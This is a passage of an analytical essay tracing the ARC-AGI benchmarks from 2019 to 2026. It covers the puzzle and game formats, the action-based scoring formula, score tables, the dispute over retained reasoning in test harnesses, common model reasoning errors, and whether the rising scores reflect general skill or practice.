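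## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games, 2019 to 2026

The prompts that Marcus, Davis and Alexander argued about were mostly short lists written once. ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is the longest series of tests designed to be unfamiliar to machines and easy for people. It has had three versions since 2019, and AI systems now do very well on all three, though their success on the third depends on the harness.

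The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the test with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills on unknown tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*. By this definition, a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence, because practice could explain it. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests and a yearly contest.

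### Puzzles with a few examples

In versions 1 and 2, each task shows pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours, usually with two to six example pairs. The rule might be that objects drop to the bottom of the grid, or that everything except the largest object disappears.

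ARC Prize publishes some of the tasks. It uses "semi-private" tasks to test commercial models, and saves the private ones for the contest, where programs run without internet access. These are some of the best scores on version 1:

| Date | System | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | Private | 20% |
| 2023 | Joint contest winners | Private | 30% |
| Late 2024 | MindsAI, a contest team | Private | 55.5% |
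| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Semi-private | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3 with 172 times as much computing | Semi-private | 87.5% |

For years, making language models bigger barely raised their scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on version 1 reached only about 34%. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 5%. Then o3, an early reasoning model trained on the public tasks, outscored every specialised program.

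ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from three companies, dated June to November 2026, that all scored 98.5% on version 1. The remaining task or two may be unusually hard, or their official answers may be wrong. A tester would need to check those tasks before counting them as failures.

Version 2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but more complex combinations of rules. It fell much faster:

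| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The first score is from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the next two are from IntuitionLabs, and the last two are from ARC Prize. Poetiq's system was a refinement loop, in which software prompts a model for an answer, checks it and prompts for a better one. ARC Prize (2025) considered such loops the year's main advance. They suit these puzzles well because any proposed rule that doesn't fit the example pairs must be wrong.

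A program can solve some of the puzzles without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes one that searches for short rules and solves 13% of the public tasks in version 2. Combined with NVARC's neural system, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, so the two methods probably fail on partly different tasks.

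By December 2026, contest programs had nearly caught up with the commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks of version 2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. A press release from Chen's team, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says the program used open-source AI.

### Games without instructions

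Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The games come without instructions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that players have to find out what each action does, which object they control and how to win. A player might press a button, see a blue square move left, and guess that they control it. If the square then touches a red tile and changes shape, that could be progress, a penalty or decoration. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

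Of the 135 games, 25 are public, with 183 levels between them, 55 are semi-private, for ARC Prize's own tests, and 55 are private, for the contest (*Schema*, 2026). The games avoid language and need only very basic knowledge, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). People could solve all of them, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system finishes it in *a* actions, its score for that level is

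min(1, (*h*/*a*)²)

Suppose the baseline for a level is 10 actions. A system that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)², or 1%. One that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 5 scores 100%, which is the maximum. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. If a game had five levels with weights from 1 to 5, a system that matched the baseline on the first two levels and then got stuck would score 3/15, or 20%.

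Squaring the ratio can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model finishes every level but takes eight times as many actions as the baseline, and each new model halves that number. The scores would be 1.6%, 6.3%, 25% and 100%. The first three models would appear to fail most of the test, although they finished all of it. A score of 25% could also come from a model that plays a few levels perfectly and can't finish the rest, so the score isn't a failure rate.

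The human result of 100% means only that people solved every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the baseline at launch as the second-best of ten players. By that standard, most of the ten would have scored below 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, from November, describes the baseline as the upper median instead. If the second-best player needed 100 actions and the median player needed 130, a system that took 200 would score 25% against the second-best player and 42% against the median. Scores from March and November may therefore not be exactly comparable.

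### From under 1% to 100%

These are the main results on version 3 in 2026:

| Model's release | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
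| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize runs its own tests on the semi-private games. The 38.3% is from OpenAI, which used the public games. The results for the last three models, except the 97.7%, come from Faisal's account of ARC Prize's 4 December announcement. ARC Prize lists the 97.7% without naming the harness, but the score is too far above 81.2% to come from the standard one.

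Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the 7.8% score scandalously bad, because people found the games fairly easy, and scandalously good, because the previous GPT model had scored 0.43%. He wrote in July that AI systems would master the games by the end of the year if the trend continued. They did so two months later, using the provider's settings.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% means it matched or beat the human baseline on every level of 55 games. But 55 games is a small sample. If the model failed on 5% of games of this kind, it would have about a 6% chance of passing all 55. The result also doesn't measure how well the model plays other kinds of games.

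Cheaper models still do badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.6% on version 3 in November. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. ARC Prize's list doesn't include the harness used for these scores, which could matter a lot. Still, a model that is good at the puzzles can be very bad at the games, and testers looking for failures in widely used products might do better to test the cheaper models.

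### The dispute over the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI blamed the official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest material when a game got long. OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's chain of thought from one action to the next, and compaction summarises old material instead of cutting it off. Together they tripled the score on the public games, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

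The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the official 7.8%, a fivefold difference, but the two scores come from different sets of games. If the settings tripled the score on the public games, the score there under the official harness must have been about 13%.

ARC Prize replied that it tests all models the same way, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. Part of the dispute was over whether it had used an older API for OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's API already had. If so, the common setup didn't treat all models equally.

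Another good reason to use a common harness is that people who make their own can build their knowledge of the games into it. At the launch, The Decoder described a harness from Duke University with which a model scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. A high score on a game the makers already know may largely reflect their own work.

This objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, because they contain nothing about the games. The human players could also remember what they had just been thinking. A test that lets a model remember is a fairer way to measure whether it can learn an unfamiliar game.

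In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
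|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

In the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score a lot. It also lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions. With the adapter, more reasoning barely changed the score, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% may be chance. The best run cost about $340 per game, so few outside testers could afford to repeat it often enough to find out.

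Constantin adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". At that setting there should be little reasoning to preserve, so the benefit may come largely from keeping a better record of the game. The winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 contest used a similar idea. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete history of its observations and actions and let it search that history with code.

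Constantin's title goes too far, though, because the model made a big difference as well as the harness. She is right that news reports compared scores from different harnesses, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. But in the standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra scored 99.9%, although that comparison mixes public and semi-private games.

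ARC Prize now reports results both in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads, and with an adapter, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads. In the standard harness, the best models still lose points, probably more because of poor note-taking than because they misunderstand the games. Poor note-taking is a real weakness, but Chollet didn't design the games to find it.

### Taking a new game for an old one

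In May, ARC Prize tried to find out why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were scoring below 1%. It wrote a correct strategy for each public game, then had AI coding agents compare that strategy with the two models' reasoning during play. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports 160 recorded runs.

One of the errors was to mistake a new game for a familiar one. For example, a model mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. A familiar puzzle similarly led a model to the wrong answer about the 300 kg boat, but this kind of mistake does more harm in a game. A player who expects Breakout will look for a ball and a bat, and every action used on this lowers the score. The games have no instructions, so the player can correct the mistake only through its own observations.

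The two models failed at nearly everything, but The Decoder lists only three patterns of error. Each pattern may include several causes, and the coding agents may have misjudged some of the runs. Even so, a tester who counted each of the 160 failed runs as a separate discovery would have greatly overestimated the number of distinct problems found.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* proposes a different bottleneck, perception. The system receives the board as a grid of numbers and has to recognise objects and their positions before it can learn any rules. If this is right, some apparent failures to learn a game are failures to read the board, similar to when language models saw extra kings on a rotated chessboard.

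Later models worked more systematically. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections by itself. It solved five games that no model had solved before. ARC Prize attributed this to better logical reasoning that helped the model explore and plan on its own.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the position and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Writing down rules probably helps with mistakes like the Breakout one, because a player with explicit rules can predict what the next action will do and notice when the prediction is wrong. The programs that Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write for board games worked similarly, but nobody asked Astra to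 write a program.

### General skill or practice

The rise from under 1% to 100% could mean that AI systems have become better at learning unfamiliar things, or that their developers have trained them on games like these. ARC Prize argues that nobody can memorise the games because many of them are hidden. But a company could still train its model on the 25 public games and any number of similar ones generated by program, and the hidden games would then be new examples of a familiar genre.

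There is some evidence of such practice on the earlier versions. *Results* doesn't show what the models trained on, but o3 had trained on the public tasks of version 1. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models used the puzzles' correct colours although the question didn't include them. The models must have seen ARC material in training, though they could have picked up the colours from web pages about the tests.

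Cognizant's model had 75 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and learned only from ARC data. After about four hours on one graphics processor, it solved about 76% of the public tasks of version 1, but only 17% of version 2. Practice on the format was enough for most of version 1, but helped much less once the rules became more complicated.

Specialised programs have also done well at the games. In a preview of version 3 in July 2025, the best system, a fairly simple network that learned by trial and error, scored 12.58%. In December 2026, the company Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56% on the private games, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, though on a different set of games. Contest programs have to run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. A system built for this one genre can evidently score well without the broad abilities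 of the largest models.

The best evidence for general skill comes from outside the games. ARC Prize's organisers point to recent mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, and argue that this work draws on the same abilities as the games do: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Practice on grid games can't explain that proof. But a model can be excellent at mathematics and bad at unfamiliar games, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to be in July, so success in mathematics doesn't establish why a model succeeds at the games.

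AI models look less capable on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, where she works, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. This is some evidence that models haven't improved very broadly, although such work also requires expertise that an untrained person wouldn't have.

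A more direct test would use a different kind of puzzle that requires similar skills but that developers are unlikely to have trained their models for. The Decoder describes one such private test, named after *The Witness*, a video game in which players draw lines through mazes and work out the rules that the symbols represent. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on one unusual combination of rules, even though it had nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3.

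That is what one would expect if Opus 5 had mainly practised ARC-style games. But ordinary updates that improve a model overall also make it get some questions wrong that it used to get right, so one worse result on one combination of rules is weak evidence. Opus 5 is also no longer a leading model. The test would be more informative if somebody ran many rare combinations, several times each, on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. If those models did about as well on rare combinations as on common ones, practice would be a poor explanation for their scores.

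The two explanations can also both be true. Someone who has played hundreds of unfamiliar games usually learns the next one faster, and this is a real skill even though it came from practice. Testers need to know how far AI systems can apply such a skill. On the current evidence, they can apply it to new games in the ARC format, and probably to some tasks beyond it.

### A fourth version

ARC Prize plans to release version 4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea rather than just known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was also looking at ways to test whether AI can improve itself. It described version 3's games as narrow because they are deterministic and have fixed goals.

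If the best models do badly on version 4 at first, that alone won't show that failures are as common as before, because its designers will probably have picked tasks that current systems fail. It is more informative to look at how long each version lasted. Here, a version has fallen when some system scores above 85%, the threshold for the contest's Grand Prize on version 2:

| Version | Released | Fell | Time |
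|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | December 2024 | About 5 years |
| 2 | March 2025 | By June 2026 | At most 15 months |
| 3 | March 2026 | September 2026, with the provider's settings | Just over 5 months |

Each version was harder for the AI systems of its day than the last, and each lasted a much shorter time. There are only three versions, however, and version 3 hasn't been beaten in the standard harness yet. Its scores also measure efficiency, not only success. But the times differ so much that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

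The tasks have also changed. In versions 1 and 2, the answer was a single grid. In version 3, a person spends about ten minutes on a game, judging by ARC Prize's estimate of nine games in an hour and a half. Version 4 is supposed to require invention, which many people find difficult. If untrained people can't do most of its tasks, it may still be a good test of AI, but it will no longer consist of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

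This may be a sign that the easy tasks are running out. In March, every leading model would have failed almost any new game in the ARC format. By November, the best model with an adapter didn't fail any of the 55 semi-private games. But ARC Prize may just find invention more interesting, and nobody designed those 55 games to defeat GPT-6.2 Astra, so a determined designer might still find a simple game that does. ARC Prize could measure how hard this has become by trying to write such games and counting how many it has to discard because current models can already play them.
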